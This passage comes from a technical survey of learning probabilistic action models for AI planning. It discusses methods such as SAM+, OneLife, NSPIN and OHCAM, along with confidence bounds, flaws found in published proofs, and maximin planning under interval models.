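In Exploding Blocksworld, a block that the agent puts down has a 0.2 probability of detonating and destroying whatever is beneath it. From the fifth problem on, R-MAX had a smaller average error than ILM, measured by variational distance, yet it reached the goal in only 9 of 50 trials on the large problems, against 17 for ILM. Ng and Petrick attribute this to R-MAX not learning from failed attempts. The number of goals reached therefore depends on both the quality of the model and how well the agent uses its actions.

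ILM's successes in Tireworld fell from 38 to 6 as the maps grew from 6 to 28 locations, although a careful driver can avoid all dead ends on every map. Ng and Petrick do not report the success probability that the learned model predicted before each attempt, so it is unclear how many failures were bad luck that the planner had allowed for and how many came from plans whose chance of success the model overestimated.

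### Rules that a language model proposes

Two recent systems use language models to write the structure of an action model and recorded data to set its numbers.

In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested their learner, OneLife, on a re-engineered version of Crafter, a survival game with monsters that move at random. OneLife learns from one recorded episode, in which a language model plays without any reward and is told to discover how the game works. For each change in the recording, a language model writes a "law", a short Python program with a precondition and an effect. Khan and colleagues chose Python over PPDDL because language models write Python much better, probably because PPDDL is rare in their training data.

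Many of the laws are wrong or contradict each other, so each gets a weight. Where several laws predict the same feature of the next state, such as a zombie's position, OneLife combines them:

p(v | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ

Here φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i assigns to value v, θᵢ is the law's weight, and the product runs over the laws whose preconditions hold. A weight of 0 removes a law. A weight of 0.5 softens it, turning a prediction of 0.8 against 0.2 into 0.67 against 0.33. The learner chooses the weights that make the recorded episode most likely. It makes the same independence assumption as SAM+.

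Khan and colleagues first mixed the real next state with altered states that break the rules of the game, for a total of 7 to 11 candidates. OneLife ranked the real state first in 18.7 per cent of cases, against 8.5 per cent for random guessing. WorldCoder, a system that writes one deterministic program for the whole game, never ranked it first.

They then compared the rewards predicted by the model with those earned in the game, which is the most direct test of whether the model overrates plans. For each of three tasks, they wrote two plans by hand and ran each plan ten times in the learned model and in the game. In the two tasks that mostly involve mining and crafting, the average rewards matched exactly for all four plans. In the third task, a weak player faces two zombies. Making a sword before fighting earned 2.0 in the game and 2.03 in the model, while fighting at once earned 1.0 in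 the game and 1.67 in the model.

The model still ranked the better plan higher in every task, so Khan and colleagues count all three as successes. But it overestimated the value of the immediate fight by two thirds, in the task where random monsters matter most. If a third plan were worth 1.5 and the model forecast it correctly, the planner would wrongly choose the immediate fight. The problem is worse when a planner searches thousands of plans instead of comparing two, because picking the highest forecast tends to select plans whose forecasts are too high.

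*A Neurosymbolic Approach for Constructing Planning Domain Models from Clinical Narratives* (Singh, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read the recordings as well. Its system, NSPIN, learned a PPDDL model of keyhole appendix removal from 2,660 surgical notes by nine surgeons. A language model turns each note into a sequence of actions and observations. It does this five times, and the system keeps what appears in more than half of the versions. The language model then fills in steps that the surgeon left out as obvious, such as securing the appendix before cutting it.

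The system estimates an outcome's probability as its frequency in these sequences and drops outcomes below 1 per cent. A precondition needs to fit only 80 per cent of the sequences, whereas SAM removes a literal that is missing from a single recorded state. The looser standard makes sense for notes, where a fact may be missing because nobody wrote it down. Finally, a language model proposes changes to the preconditions, and the system accepts only those that do not worsen its predictions on held-out notes.

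Singh and colleagues trained a model on eight surgeons' notes and tested it on the ninth's, repeating this for each surgeon. The model's top prediction of the observation after an action was correct 88 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for a PPDDL model that a language model wrote without data. Preconditions were harder to learn. They wrongly ruled out the surgeon's next step in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent before the language model revised them and 68 per cent in the model written without data. A clinical expert also judged that the model written without data gave an unrealistically high probability of injury when placing a port, the opening for an instrument. Language models were thus more useful for suggesting and revising conditions than for supplying probabilities.

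The same language model processed the training and test sequences, so NSPIN's probabilities describe how often an outcome appears in notes that a language model has completed, which may differ from how often it happens in surgery. The 1 per cent cut-off also conflicts with one use that Singh and colleagues propose, training simulators that include rare complications. They did not execute any plans, so their results do not measure how often a plan from the learned action model would fail.

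### Random effects and faulty records

An action that sometimes fails and a sensor that sometimes misreads can produce the same recordings. If an effect is missing from 5 of 100 recordings, the action may fail one time in twenty, or it may always work and the sensor may have misread five states. A planner should account for real failures but ignore sensor errors.

The literature sometimes confuses learning from noisy observations with learning probabilistic actions. In 2012, Kira Mourão and colleagues published a learner for noisy and incomplete observations. Ng and Petrick list it among learners of probabilistic actions, but Martínez and colleagues say that it does not consider uncertain effects. The second description fits the paper's title, which mentions STRIPS operators, the classical kind of action with certain effects. Martínez and colleagues credit a learner that Mourão published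 in 2014 with handling uncertain effects.

Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, treat the irregularities as errors in the record. Their learner, OHCAM, assumes that effects are certain but may depend on conditions: wiping a plate cleans it if the sponge is clean and dirties it otherwise. For each possible effect, OHCAM scores hypotheses about when the effect occurs:

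L = (number of conditions) · log α + (number of wrong predictions) · log ε

Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1, so each condition and each wrong prediction lowers a hypothesis's score. A single contrary recording lowers the score but does not eliminate the hypothesis. OHCAM also chooses its own experiments, favouring actions for which the best remaining hypotheses make different predictions.

After 100 actions, plans from OHCAM's models solved at least 96 per cent of the test tasks in five of six domains, and 70 per cent in the sixth. A task counted as solved only if the plan ran without a failed action and reached the goal. Jewett and colleagues then corrupted random facts in the observations and allowed 250 actions instead of 100. OHCAM's results declined gradually as the noise rose to 40 per cent, while Conditional-SAM's dropped sharply. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues built Conditional-SAM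 to learn conditional effects. Its guarantee assumes correct records, and one misread state can eliminate a true hypothesis.

They also tested OHCAM with a Kinova robot arm on two table-top tasks, cleaning plates and stacking blocks, some of them magnetic. After 250 actions in each, its models solved all ten stacking problems and all five cleaning problems, while a model without conditional effects solved 20 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. Jewett and colleagues estimate the noise in their system at about 5 per cent and attribute it to both perception and execution. Execution errors change what actually happens, but OHCAM treats them as recording errors, as it does perception errors.

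Learning a deterministic model does little harm when slips are rare, but much more when they are common. For example, the slippery gripper of Pasula and colleagues lifts a block with probability 0.7 when dry and 0.33 when wet. In 100 attempts with a dry gripper, the hypothesis "the lift works" makes about 30 wrong predictions and "the lift fails" about 70. OHCAM's score therefore favours "the lift works", and its lead grows with every further attempt. A planner using the learned model then treats three dry lifts in a row as certain to succeed, when the real chance is 0.7³, or about 0.34. For a wet gripper, OHCAM learns that lifting never works, and the score's preference for this hypothesis also grows with more attempts.

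Mistaking sensor errors for random effects mostly makes a planner too cautious. Suppose an action always works but the sensor misses its effect 5 per cent of the time. A learner that counts outcomes estimates the effect's probability at about 0.95, so the planner calculates a 0.6 probability of success for a ten-step plan of such actions, although the plan would never fail. Sensor errors do more harm to SAM+. If a sensor misses a precondition in 5 per cent of the recorded states, the chance that SAM+ has wrongly dropped it after 60 recordings is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The learned model may then allow the action where it cannot be taken.

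Whole trajectories sometimes show whether a recorded change was real or a misreading, because real changes last until another action reverses them and misreadings usually do not. In the coffee domain, no action dries the robot, so if a trajectory records a wet robot in one state and a dry one in the next, at least one reading is wrong. A learner that cuts trajectories into separate transitions and pools them loses part of this evidence, since it no longer checks whether a change lasted. The 2007 learner of noisy rules has the same limitation. Jewett and colleagues class it as robust to noise, and its noise outcome does cover misread states, but it also covers real effects such as a toppled stack and does not distinguish the two.

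### From test scores to a new problem

These experiments measure only average performance on problems like the test problems, but they cover much that the proofs leave out, including physical robots, faulty sensors and outside events.

Even for similar problems, small tests leave the failure rate very uncertain. A robot that fails 26 per cent of its tasks would still complete ten in a row about one time in twenty. If Jewett and colleagues' ten stacking tasks were a random sample, ten successes would not rule out a failure rate of about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

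More tests would narrow this margin, but only for tasks of the same kind. A planner facing a new goal may choose actions that hardly appeared in the tests, and even a large error on those actions would barely change the test average. Juba and Stern prove that, at the chosen confidence, the lower ends of SAM+'s ranges give a lower bound on a policy's success probability for any start and goal in the domain, provided the records are correct and the effects are independent. Variational distances, rankings and goal counts, however good, give no such bound for an untested problem.

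## Proof that learned probabilities are right when effects are independent

SAM+ returns an interval model, which has a range for each probability instead of a single number, to get a bound that holds for untested problems. Satia and Lave studied decision processes of this kind in 1973, and Juba and Stern adapted the idea to PPDDL. An interval model represents every ordinary model whose probabilities lie within the ranges. A policy's worst-case success probability is its lowest success probability under any of those models.

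Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, write down the property that makes the worst case useful. In the terms used here, it is

min Pr[π reaches the goal under M] ≤ Pr[π reaches the goal in reality]

where the minimum runs over all models M inside the ranges. The inequality holds whenever the real model is one of them, and then it holds for every policy and every goal at once. A planner can therefore search thousands of policies without the danger of picking one whose bound is too high. The proof only has to show that the ranges contain the real probabilities.

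### What SAM+ computes

SAM+ takes a set of trajectories and a small number δ′, the error probability allowed for a single range. It sets an action's preconditions to the literals that were true in every recorded state in which the robot took the action. SAM ends up with the same preconditions by removing literals. An action that was never recorded keeps all literals as preconditions, including both is-wet and ¬is-wet, so the learned model never allows it.

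For the effects, SAM+ makes two counts for each action and each literal ℓ:

- n, the number of chances: recorded uses of the action in states where ℓ was absent;
- k, the number of changes: those chances after which ℓ was present.

It skips the uninformative transitions in which ℓ already held. The range for the probability that ℓ appears then depends on how often it did:

- sometimes (0 < k < n): k/n ± √(ln(2/δ′) / 2n)
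- always (k = n): from 1 − ln(1/δ′)/n to 1
- never (k = 0): from 0 to ln(1/δ′)/n

SAM+ cuts off any part of the range below 0 or above 1. If n = 0, the range is all of [0, 1], but the planner never needs it because SAM+, like SAM, makes the literal a precondition in that case.

Every state lacks exactly one of the two literals of each fluent, so one range per fluent applies: the one for the literal that is missing. Under the assumption of independent effects, the probability of a next state is a product:

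Pr[s′ | s, a] = ∏ p(ℓ) × ∏ (1 − p(ℓ))

The first product runs over the missing literals that appear in s′, and the second over those that stay missing. Replacing p(ℓ) with the lower end of its range, and 1 − p(ℓ) with 1 minus the upper end, gives a lower bound on the step's probability. Juba and Stern multiply these bounds along each trajectory that reaches the goal and add up the results. The sum never exceeds the worst-case success probability, but it can be much lower. For example, if a coin's range for heads is 0.4 to 0.6 and both sides lead to the goal, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, although success is certain.

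Independence keeps the number of ranges small. The coffee robot has five fluents and seven actions, so there are 2 × 5 × 7 = 70 pairs of an action and a literal. Without any assumption about the effects, Juba and Stern count |A| · 2^|F| · (2^|F| − 1) probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions and |F| the number of fluents. For the same robot, that is 6,944 probabilities, and each has to be estimated from visits to a single state. SAM+ instead pools visits to all the states in which the literal was absent.

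The pairs refer to particular objects, so driving one truck and driving another count as separate actions. Juba and Stern think it is straightforward to share data between them, as SAM's version with variables does, as long as no action in the recordings has the same object for two of its parameters.

### A misprint in the "always" case

The 2022 paper appears to contain a misprint in the condition for the "always" formula. As printed, the literal must have newly appeared at least once, and it must be present after the action in every transition where it was present before. Suppose the robot leaves the office dry 1,000 times and gets wet 900 times. No transition starts with a wet robot, so the printed condition holds, and with δ′ = 0.001 the formula returns a range from 0.993 to 1. The real probability, 0.9, is well below this range.

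The condition makes sense if it refers to transitions where the literal was *absent* before the action, and the proof counts exactly those transitions. The three cases above follow this reading. The problem doesn't arise in Juba and Stern's separate worked example because it uses only two formulas and applies the "sometimes" formula to literals that always changed.

### Why the ranges shrink at different rates

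The "sometimes" range shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many chances. The other two ranges shrink like 1/n. A frequency computed from n independent draws typically differs from the real probability p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). This difference is largest at p = 0.5, and the "sometimes" formula allows for that worst case whatever p is.

For a literal that has never appeared, the range runs up to the largest p that keeps n misses in a row plausible. The probability of n misses is about e^(−pn), which depends only on the product pn, so doubling the number of chances halves the largest plausible p. With δ′ = 0.01, 100 chances give a "never" range 0.046 wide and a "sometimes" range 0.33 wide. With 10,000 chances, the widths are 0.00046 and 0.033.

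Both formulas are looser than they need to be. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die thrown five times without showing a one. With an error probability of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality, the basis of the "sometimes" formula, puts the probability of a one between 0 and 0.55. The "never" formula lowers the upper end to 0.46, and an exact calculation, 1 − 0.1^(1/5), lowers it to 0.37. With only three throws, the "never" formula gives a higher upper end than Hoeffding's inequality, 0.77 against 0.71, so Juba and Stern's remark that it gives smaller ranges is true only after the first few chances. The 2024 paper also reports that sharper statistical methods, together with knowledge of the model's structure, cut the data needed for a given precision by up to a factor of a hundred.

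### The safety theorem

The theorem has a part that is certain and a part that holds with a chosen confidence.

The learned preconditions always include the real ones, as they do when effects are deterministic. This part of the guarantee holds with certainty for any set of recordings, however unrepresentative.

The other part is that if δ′ = δ / (2|F||A|), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training trajectories, every range contains the real probability. The proof handles each pair of literal and action separately.

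Suppose the literal changed sometimes. Each chance is a yes-or-no draw with the same probability p, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[ |k/n − p| ≥ γ ] ≤ 2e^(−2γ²n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ′ and solving for γ gives γ = √(ln(2/δ′) / 2n), which is the half-width in the formula.

Now suppose the literal never changed. If p were at least ε, the probability of n misses in a row would be at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn), which equals δ′ when ε = ln(1/δ′)/n. So if p lies above the "never" range, recordings in which the literal never changes have probability at most δ′. For a literal that always changed, the same argument applies to 1 − p, the probability that it fails to appear.

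There are 2|F||A| pairs of a literal and an action. The probability that at least one range is wrong is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, 2|F||A| × δ′ = δ. This bound holds whether or not the errors are related. Having more pairs has little effect because δ′ appears only inside a logarithm, which grows by ln 10, or about 2.3, when there are ten times as many pairs.

The proof has a small gap here. SAM+ chooses among the three formulas after seeing the counts, so a range can be wrong in three ways, but Juba and Stern count the failure probability δ′ for only one. Counting all three lowers the guaranteed confidence to 1 − 3δ at worst. Dividing δ′ by three restores the original guarantee and adds only ln 3, about 1.1, to each logarithm.

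Juba and Stern point out that a model in which every range is [0, 1] is safe for any real model "but useless". Under it, the worst-case success probability is 0 for every policy that has to change anything. They therefore also prove approximate completeness, meaning that with enough trajectories, the learned model still allows policies nearly as successful as those that produced the data.

The choice of δ moves the model between these extremes. A smaller δ means more confidence and wider ranges, and as δ approaches 0 every range grows to [0, 1]. The 2022 paper reverses this in one sentence ("increasing δ increases the range"), just after describing δ as the confidence. In the formulas, the ranges narrow as δ rises because ln(1/δ) falls. A user who followed the sentence and entered 0.95 for 95 per cent confidence would get "never" ranges 58 times narrower, for a single literal, than with the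 correct entry of 0.05.

### When the number of chances is random

Hoeffding's inequality applies when the number of draws is fixed in advance. In a recording, the number of chances depends on earlier outcomes. For example, a robot that retries until it succeeds produces more chances when it is unlucky, and it always stops on a success.

Juba and Stern deal with this in half a sentence. They call the number of chances "a valid stopping time", meaning that the decision to stop depends only on what has happened so far, and then apply the inequality as if the number were fixed. This doesn't follow, because although the difference between k and p × n still averages zero under such a stopping rule, large deviations can be more likely than the inequality allows.

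Under the worst stopping rule, the robot attempts an action, undoes the result whenever the action works, and tries again, and the recording ends as soon as the "sometimes" range excludes the real probability. Juba and Stern let a trajectory end on any property of what has happened so far, so their theorem covers this rule. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that ranges of this type, recomputed after every draw, eventually exclude the real probability with probability 1. The theorem as printed is therefore false for this rule if there is no limit on the length of a recording. The range is less likely to fail over realistic lengths. For a fair coin and δ′ = 0.05, the usual normal approximation for repeated looks gives about a 17 per cent chance that the range is wrong at some point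 between 100 and 100,000 tosses.

Nobody would collect data this way on purpose, but an operator who halts the robot for repairs after a run of failures follows a milder version of the rule. Kueffner and colleagues found a similar error in six earlier methods that compute ranges, gather more data if the ranges are too wide, and compute them again with the same error probability. In their illustration, a learner stops once its range is narrow enough. For a single action and Hoeffding's formula, that rule is harmless away from 0 and 1, because the width depends only on the number of draws. Rules that react to the observed frequency cause the trouble.

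The "never" and "always" formulas remain valid under any stopping rule. We can treat each pair of a literal and an action as having an endless list of outcomes drawn in advance. Each chance uncovers the next entry, so the recordings show the first n entries. A "never" range is wrong only if all n entries are misses and n is greater than ln(1/δ′)/p. In that case the first n₀ entries are all misses, where n₀ is the smallest whole number above ln(1/δ′)/p. This has probability (1 − p)^n₀, which is below δ′, and n₀ does not depend on the stopping rule. The same argument works for "always" with hits and misses swapped.

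The "sometimes" formula also remains valid under plain retrying. Suppose that in each of m trajectories the robot repeats the action until the literal appears and then never needs the action again. The number of changes is exactly m, and only n is random. The range lies below p only if n reaches a threshold n₁ fixed in advance by m, p and δ′. In that case the first n₁ entries of the list contain at most m changes, which has probability at most δ′/2 by Hoeffding's inequality for the fixed number n₁. The range lies above p only if n stays at or below another fixed threshold, which also has probability at most δ′/2. This argument no longer works if the robot may give up after a few tries, because the number of changes then varies too.

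### What a bound for every count costs

A general repair needs ranges that, with probability 1 − δ′, contain the true value at all counts simultaneously. Statisticians call a series of such ranges a confidence sequence, and there are several ways to build one. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that this guarantee is equivalent to the range being right with the same probability at any random count, however that count comes about.

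If the recordings cannot contain more than T chances, for example because there are m trajectories of at most T/m steps, it is enough to apply Hoeffding's inequality at each count up to T with error probability δ′/T. This changes ln(2/δ′) in the formula to ln(2T/δ′). The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contain the proof for errors in one direction.

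Without a maximum, the learner can spread δ′ over all counts by giving count n the share 6/(π²n²), since these shares add up to 1. Howard and colleagues spread it over blocks of counts instead, each block a fixed factor longer than the last, and use a single bound for each block. For yes-or-no outcomes, their formula becomes

k/n ± 0.85 √( (ln ln 2n + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ′)) / n )

Kueffner and colleagues test every candidate value q for the probability. Before each draw, the learner forecasts the outcome from the earlier draws. After the draw, it divides the probability that its forecast gave to the outcome by the probability under q, and it multiplies these ratios together as the draws come in. If q is the real value, the expected product stays at 1, and by a result called Ville's inequality the product ever reaches 1/δ′ with probability at most δ′. The range consists of all q whose product is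 still below 1/δ′. For forecasts that start from a uniform distribution, the condition for keeping q simplifies to

q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) > δ′ · k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The table compares the half-widths for 500 changes in 1,000 chances with δ′ = 0.001.

| Range | Right at | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| SAM+, "sometimes" formula | one count fixed in advance | 0.062 |
| Hoeffding with δ′/T, T = 10,000 | every count up to 10,000 | 0.092 |
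| Hoeffding with shares 6/(π²n²) | every count | 0.105 |
| One bound per block of counts | every count | 0.079 |
| Test of each candidate value | every count | 0.071 |

The test's interval is 15 per cent wider here, but it is no wider when the frequency is far from one half. With 900 changes in 1,000 chances, the other four half-widths stay the same, so SAM+ returns 0.838 to 0.962. The test returns 0.851 to 0.938, which is narrower and holds at every count. In simulations by Kueffner and colleagues, a version of the test that bounds a policy's value directly was sometimes more precise than an exact method for a single fixed count. SAM+ could close the gap in its proof by replacing only the "sometimes" formula. The "never" and "always" cases don't need the repair, and using the test there would add about ln(n + 1) to the logarithm.

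### What the theorem assumes

The learner needs complete, correct observations of every state, because sensor errors can cause it to discard real preconditions. The list of fluents must also be complete enough for the state to determine the probabilities. If no fluent records how hard it is raining, and all the recordings come from one stormy week, the learned range for the probability of getting wet may not hold in other weather.

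The recordings must also include all the draws. Stern and Juba learned from successfully executed plans, and leaving out the failures does no harm when effects are certain. When effects are random, it can make the learned probabilities badly wrong. If an archive keeps only the trips on which the robot stayed dry, 300 exits without an umbrella produce a "never" range close to 0 for an effect with probability 0.9. A confidence sequence doesn't fix this, because the kept trips are a selection from the list of outcomes and not its first n entries. The trajectories don't have to reach their goals, though, and Juba and Stern do not require them to follow a fixed or known policy.

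Preconditions must be conjunctive, meaning a list of literals that all have to hold. Suppose an action requires an umbrella or a raincoat. One recording shows the robot with only an umbrella, and another shows it with only a raincoat. Neither literal is in both states, so SAM+ drops both, and the learned model allows the action when the robot has neither. Two accurate recordings are therefore enough to make the non-probabilistic part of the theorem fail.

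One of the two assumptions behind independent effects is that a literal has the same probability of appearing in every state where the action is allowed and the literal is absent. The slippery gripper of Pasula and colleagues violates this assumption, since it lifts a block with probability 0.7 when dry and 0.33 when wet. If nine in ten recorded lifts are dry, the observed frequency of success settles near 0.66. SAM+ returns a range that narrows around this number as data accumulate, so it ends up wrong for both the dry and the wet gripper. Juba and Stern write that SAM+ extends easily to probabilities that depend on a small, fixed number of fluents, which amounts to keeping separate counts for each combination of the fluents' values.

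The other assumption is that literals change independently of one another within a single step. The product formula for the next state depends on it, and so does every success probability that a planner computes from the ranges. The ranges for single literals hold without it, because each uses only its own counts and the error probabilities can be added whether or not the changes are independent. Deng and Juba drop this assumption.

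## Confidence in the training sample and the chance that one execution succeeds

A learned model with correct ranges may still be too cautious to be useful, so Juba and Stern also bound how often its policies succeed. Their completeness theorem contains both a confidence and a success rate, which are easy to confuse.

The theorem assumes that planning problems, each with a starting state and a goal, come from a fixed distribution D. To produce the training data, a demonstrator (a human operator or an existing planner) receives m problems drawn independently from D, chooses a policy for each and executes it once. Let p be the probability that such a run reaches its goal, and L the average number of actions in a run. If m is large enough, then:

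*With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the training trajectories, the best policies in the learned model solve new problems from D with probability at least p − ε.*

The user chooses δ and ε. "Best" here means the policy with the highest worst-case success probability.

### What the two probabilities refer to

The confidence 1 − 2δ refers to the training trajectories. Once these are collected, the learned model is fixed, so its policies either reach the success rate p − ε or they don't. The success rate covers both the draw of a new problem and the random effects during execution.

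The introduction of the 2022 paper conflates confidence in the training sample with the chance that one execution succeeds when it promises a model that matches reality "with high probability over both the training data and policy execution". Whether the ranges are right depends only on the training data.

Because p − ε is an average over problems, the chance of success on a given problem may be far lower. Juba and Stern give the example of a distribution in which half the problems cannot be solved. If the demonstrator succeeds with probability 0.8 on each of the others, then p is 0.4, but the chance of success on any one problem is either 0 or 0.8. Repeated attempts at an unsolvable problem will all fail.

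Policies can have a high average success rate and still fail often on some problems. If they succeed 80 per cent of the time overall, up to 40 per cent of the problems could have a success probability of one half, if the rest always succeed (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8). The loss ε can also be spread unevenly across problems. On a type of problem that makes up a share q of D, the learned model may do worse than the demonstrator by up to ε/q. With ε = 0.05, that is 10 percentage points for a type that makes up half the problems, and the model may fail every time on a type that makes up one problem in twenty.

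Schnitzer and colleagues separate uncertainty about the problem from chance during execution. In one test, a drone must reach a target zone without hitting obstacles, in wind that varies from day to day. They checked a learned policy on 300 sampled sets of weather conditions. With 99 per cent confidence over the samples, at most 2.7 per cent of new weather conditions give the policy a success probability below 0.71. The 99 per cent refers to confidence in the sample, the 2.7 per cent to the share of weather conditions, and the 0.71 to the chance that a single flight succeeds. The measured share of conditions below that 0.71 threshold was 0.3 per cent, so the bound was cautious.

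For a single problem, a user of SAM+ can rely on the safety theorem, check a policy's worst-case success probability before each execution, and decline to run the policy if that probability is too low. If the ranges are right, the worst-case probability for an unsolvable problem is 0.

### A thousand executions of policies from one model

Suppose δ = 0.025 and p − ε = 0.80, so the theorem gives 95 per cent confidence in a success rate of at least 80 per cent. Someone collects the trajectories, learns one model, and uses it on 1,000 new problems from D, with one execution each.

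If the sample was good and each execution succeeds independently with probability exactly 0.80, the number of successes in 1,000 executions averages 800, with a standard deviation of about 13. It almost always falls between 760 and 840.

If the sample was bad, the theorem gives no guarantee. For example, the recordings may have included unusually many dry exits without an umbrella, so that the learned range for the probability of getting wet lies below the real probability. This error then affects every execution of every policy that relies on walking out without an umbrella.

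Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, which is a lower bound on the chance of success averaged over training samples. If many teams each collected their own recordings, learned their own model and ran one policy, at least 76 per cent of the runs would succeed on average. But the product does not show whether the failures are spread evenly across training samples or concentrated in a few. The table compares two cases that both have an average of 0.76. In the first, every execution has a 0.76 chance of success, independently of the rest. In the second, 95 per cent of samples lead to a success rate of 0.80 and the other 5 per cent lead to policies that never succeed, which the theorem allows.

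| In 1,000 executions from one model | 0.76 on every execution | 0.80 or 0, depending on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 760 | 760 |
| Standard deviation | 13.5 | 175 |
| Chance of fewer than 700 successes | below 0.001% | 5% |

Running more executions shrinks the spread in the number of failures, relative to the total, if the failures are independent, but not if they all depend on whether one training sample produced a good model. A company that puts one learned model into a thousand robots therefore has a 5 per cent risk that all of them fail, whereas independent failures would give it a predictable repair bill.

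The 0.76 also adds no information about the model in hand, which has a fixed success rate that is at least 0.80 if the training sample was good and unknown otherwise. Once the recordings have been collected, 0.95 is not necessarily the probability that this particular model is good. Suppose the demonstrator reached the goal in 85 per cent of runs, but the planner computes worst-case success probabilities of around 0.1 for typical problems. This sample is evidently one of the bad ones, even though the confidence before collection was 0.95.

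Executions are evidence about the sample. If the success rate really were 0.80, the chance of 25 or fewer successes in the first 50 executions would be about two in a million, so a user who saw that few could conclude that the model was bad. But by then the robot would have failed at least 25 times, and the theorem is meant to give some assurance before the first execution.

### Guarantees that average over the data

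Some guarantees in robotics are averages, like the 0.76 figure. They often come from conformal prediction, which uses a held-out calibration set to choose a threshold that a new case stays within with a chosen probability. That probability, called the coverage, is averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives a formula for the coverage of a single fixed calibration set. With N calibration examples and an allowed miss rate of α, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − C and C, where C is (N + 1)α rounded down. For a task with a Jenga tower, N is 30 and α is 0.10, so the parameters are 28 and 3. The average coverage is 0.903, as intended, but 41 per cent of calibration sets give a coverage below 0.90 and about 4 per cent give one below 0.80. The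 coverage stays at that lower level for as long as the same set is used.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) describes the remedy, which is to choose a miss rate stricter than α so that the coverage is about 1 − α or better with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set. Like the guarantee of SAM+, this one has one probability for the data and another for what happens afterwards. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), which calibrates on 100 robots, keeps the averaged form and warns that the loss measured for an individual calibration split can exceed the bound.

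### How a planner maximises the worst case

A planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case success probability. Juba and Stern call this value the maximin success probability, because the planner maximises a minimum.

Suppose the robot must get outside dry, and the office has a front exit and a side exit. The recordings contain only 40 uses of the front exit but 1,000 of the side exit. With an error probability of 0.01 for each range, the SAM+ formulas give these results:

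| Exit | Recorded uses | Stayed dry | Observed frequency | Range for staying dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.64 to 1 |
| Side | 1,000 | 850 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 |

A planner that goes by the observed frequencies picks the front exit. A maximin planner picks the side exit, because the lower end of its range is 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the front exit. This choice lowers the chance of success by about 10 percentage points if the front exit really keeps the robot dry 95 per cent of the time, and raises it by about 15 if the real figure is 70 per cent. After 400 front exits with the same observed frequency, the lower end of the front exit's range is 0.82 and the maximin planner switches to it.

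With longer policies, the planner works backwards from the goal. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the calculation as a game between the agent and an opponent, called nature, who picks the probabilities. Each state gets a value, which is 1 for goal states and starts at 0 for the others. The planner then updates the other states repeatedly by the rule

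V(s) = max over a of [ min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where P runs over all the probabilities inside the ranges. For each action, nature chooses the probabilities that are worst for the agent, and the agent then takes the action that is best under that choice.

When every next state has its own range, there is a quick way to find nature's choice. Give every next state the lower end of its range, then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the state that has the lowest value. Suppose a trip for coffee can end in three ways:

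- The robot is dry and has coffee. The value is 1 and the range is 0.5 to 0.8.
- The robot is dry but has no coffee. The value is 0.6, since it can try again, and the range is 0.1 to 0.4.
- The robot is wet. The value is 0 and the range is 0.05 to 0.2.

The lower ends add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 of probability to assign. Adding 0.15 to the probability of getting wet brings it to its maximum of 0.2. The remaining 0.20 goes to the outcome where the robot is dry but has no coffee, bringing its probability to 0.3. The worst-case value of the trip is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68.

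SAM+ gives a probability range for each literal instead of each next state, and the probability of a next state is a product of several factors. The worst case therefore always has each literal's probability at one end of its range, but finding the worst combination of ends may take longer. Juba and Stern cite planners for such models that Delgado, Sanner and De Barros published in 2011.

SAM+ assumes that a literal's probability is the same in every state, but the rule above lets nature choose it again in each state. Suppose a policy takes the same action in two different states and succeeds only if a literal appears the first time and fails to appear the second time. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest possible success probability is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, since both steps share one probability. The rule gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, because nature can choose 0.4 in the first state and 0.6 in the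 second. This is still a valid lower bound, because nature's separate choices include all the shared ones, but it is lower than necessary. Suilen and colleagues report that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard in general when choices in different states depend on each other, so planners usually accept the looser bound.

### Why enough recordings lead to a useful model

The completeness proof only has to find one policy that does well in the learned model, because a planner that maximises the worst case will do at least as well. The proof uses a policy that copies the demonstrator until the next action is one that appears too rarely in the recordings, then stops, which counts as a failure. It has to show that stopping early is rare and that the ranges for the actions the policy does take are narrow.

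Juba and Stern call an action useful if it appears in a large enough share of the demonstrator's trajectories, here at least ε/(4|A|), where |A| is the number of actions. (Their printed definition requires a share of "at least 1 − ε", which almost no action would reach, but the proofs use "at least ε".) At most |A| actions fall below the threshold, so at most ε/4 of the trajectories contain any of them. Stopping the demonstrator's policy before any such action therefore lowers its probability of success by at most ε/4.

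For the coffee robot, with seven actions and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.4 per cent of trajectories. An emergency action that the demonstrator uses once in a thousand runs falls below this threshold, so the proof removes it. The learned model may still contain the action, but the theorem doesn't assume that it does, so problems that need the action may have no good policy.

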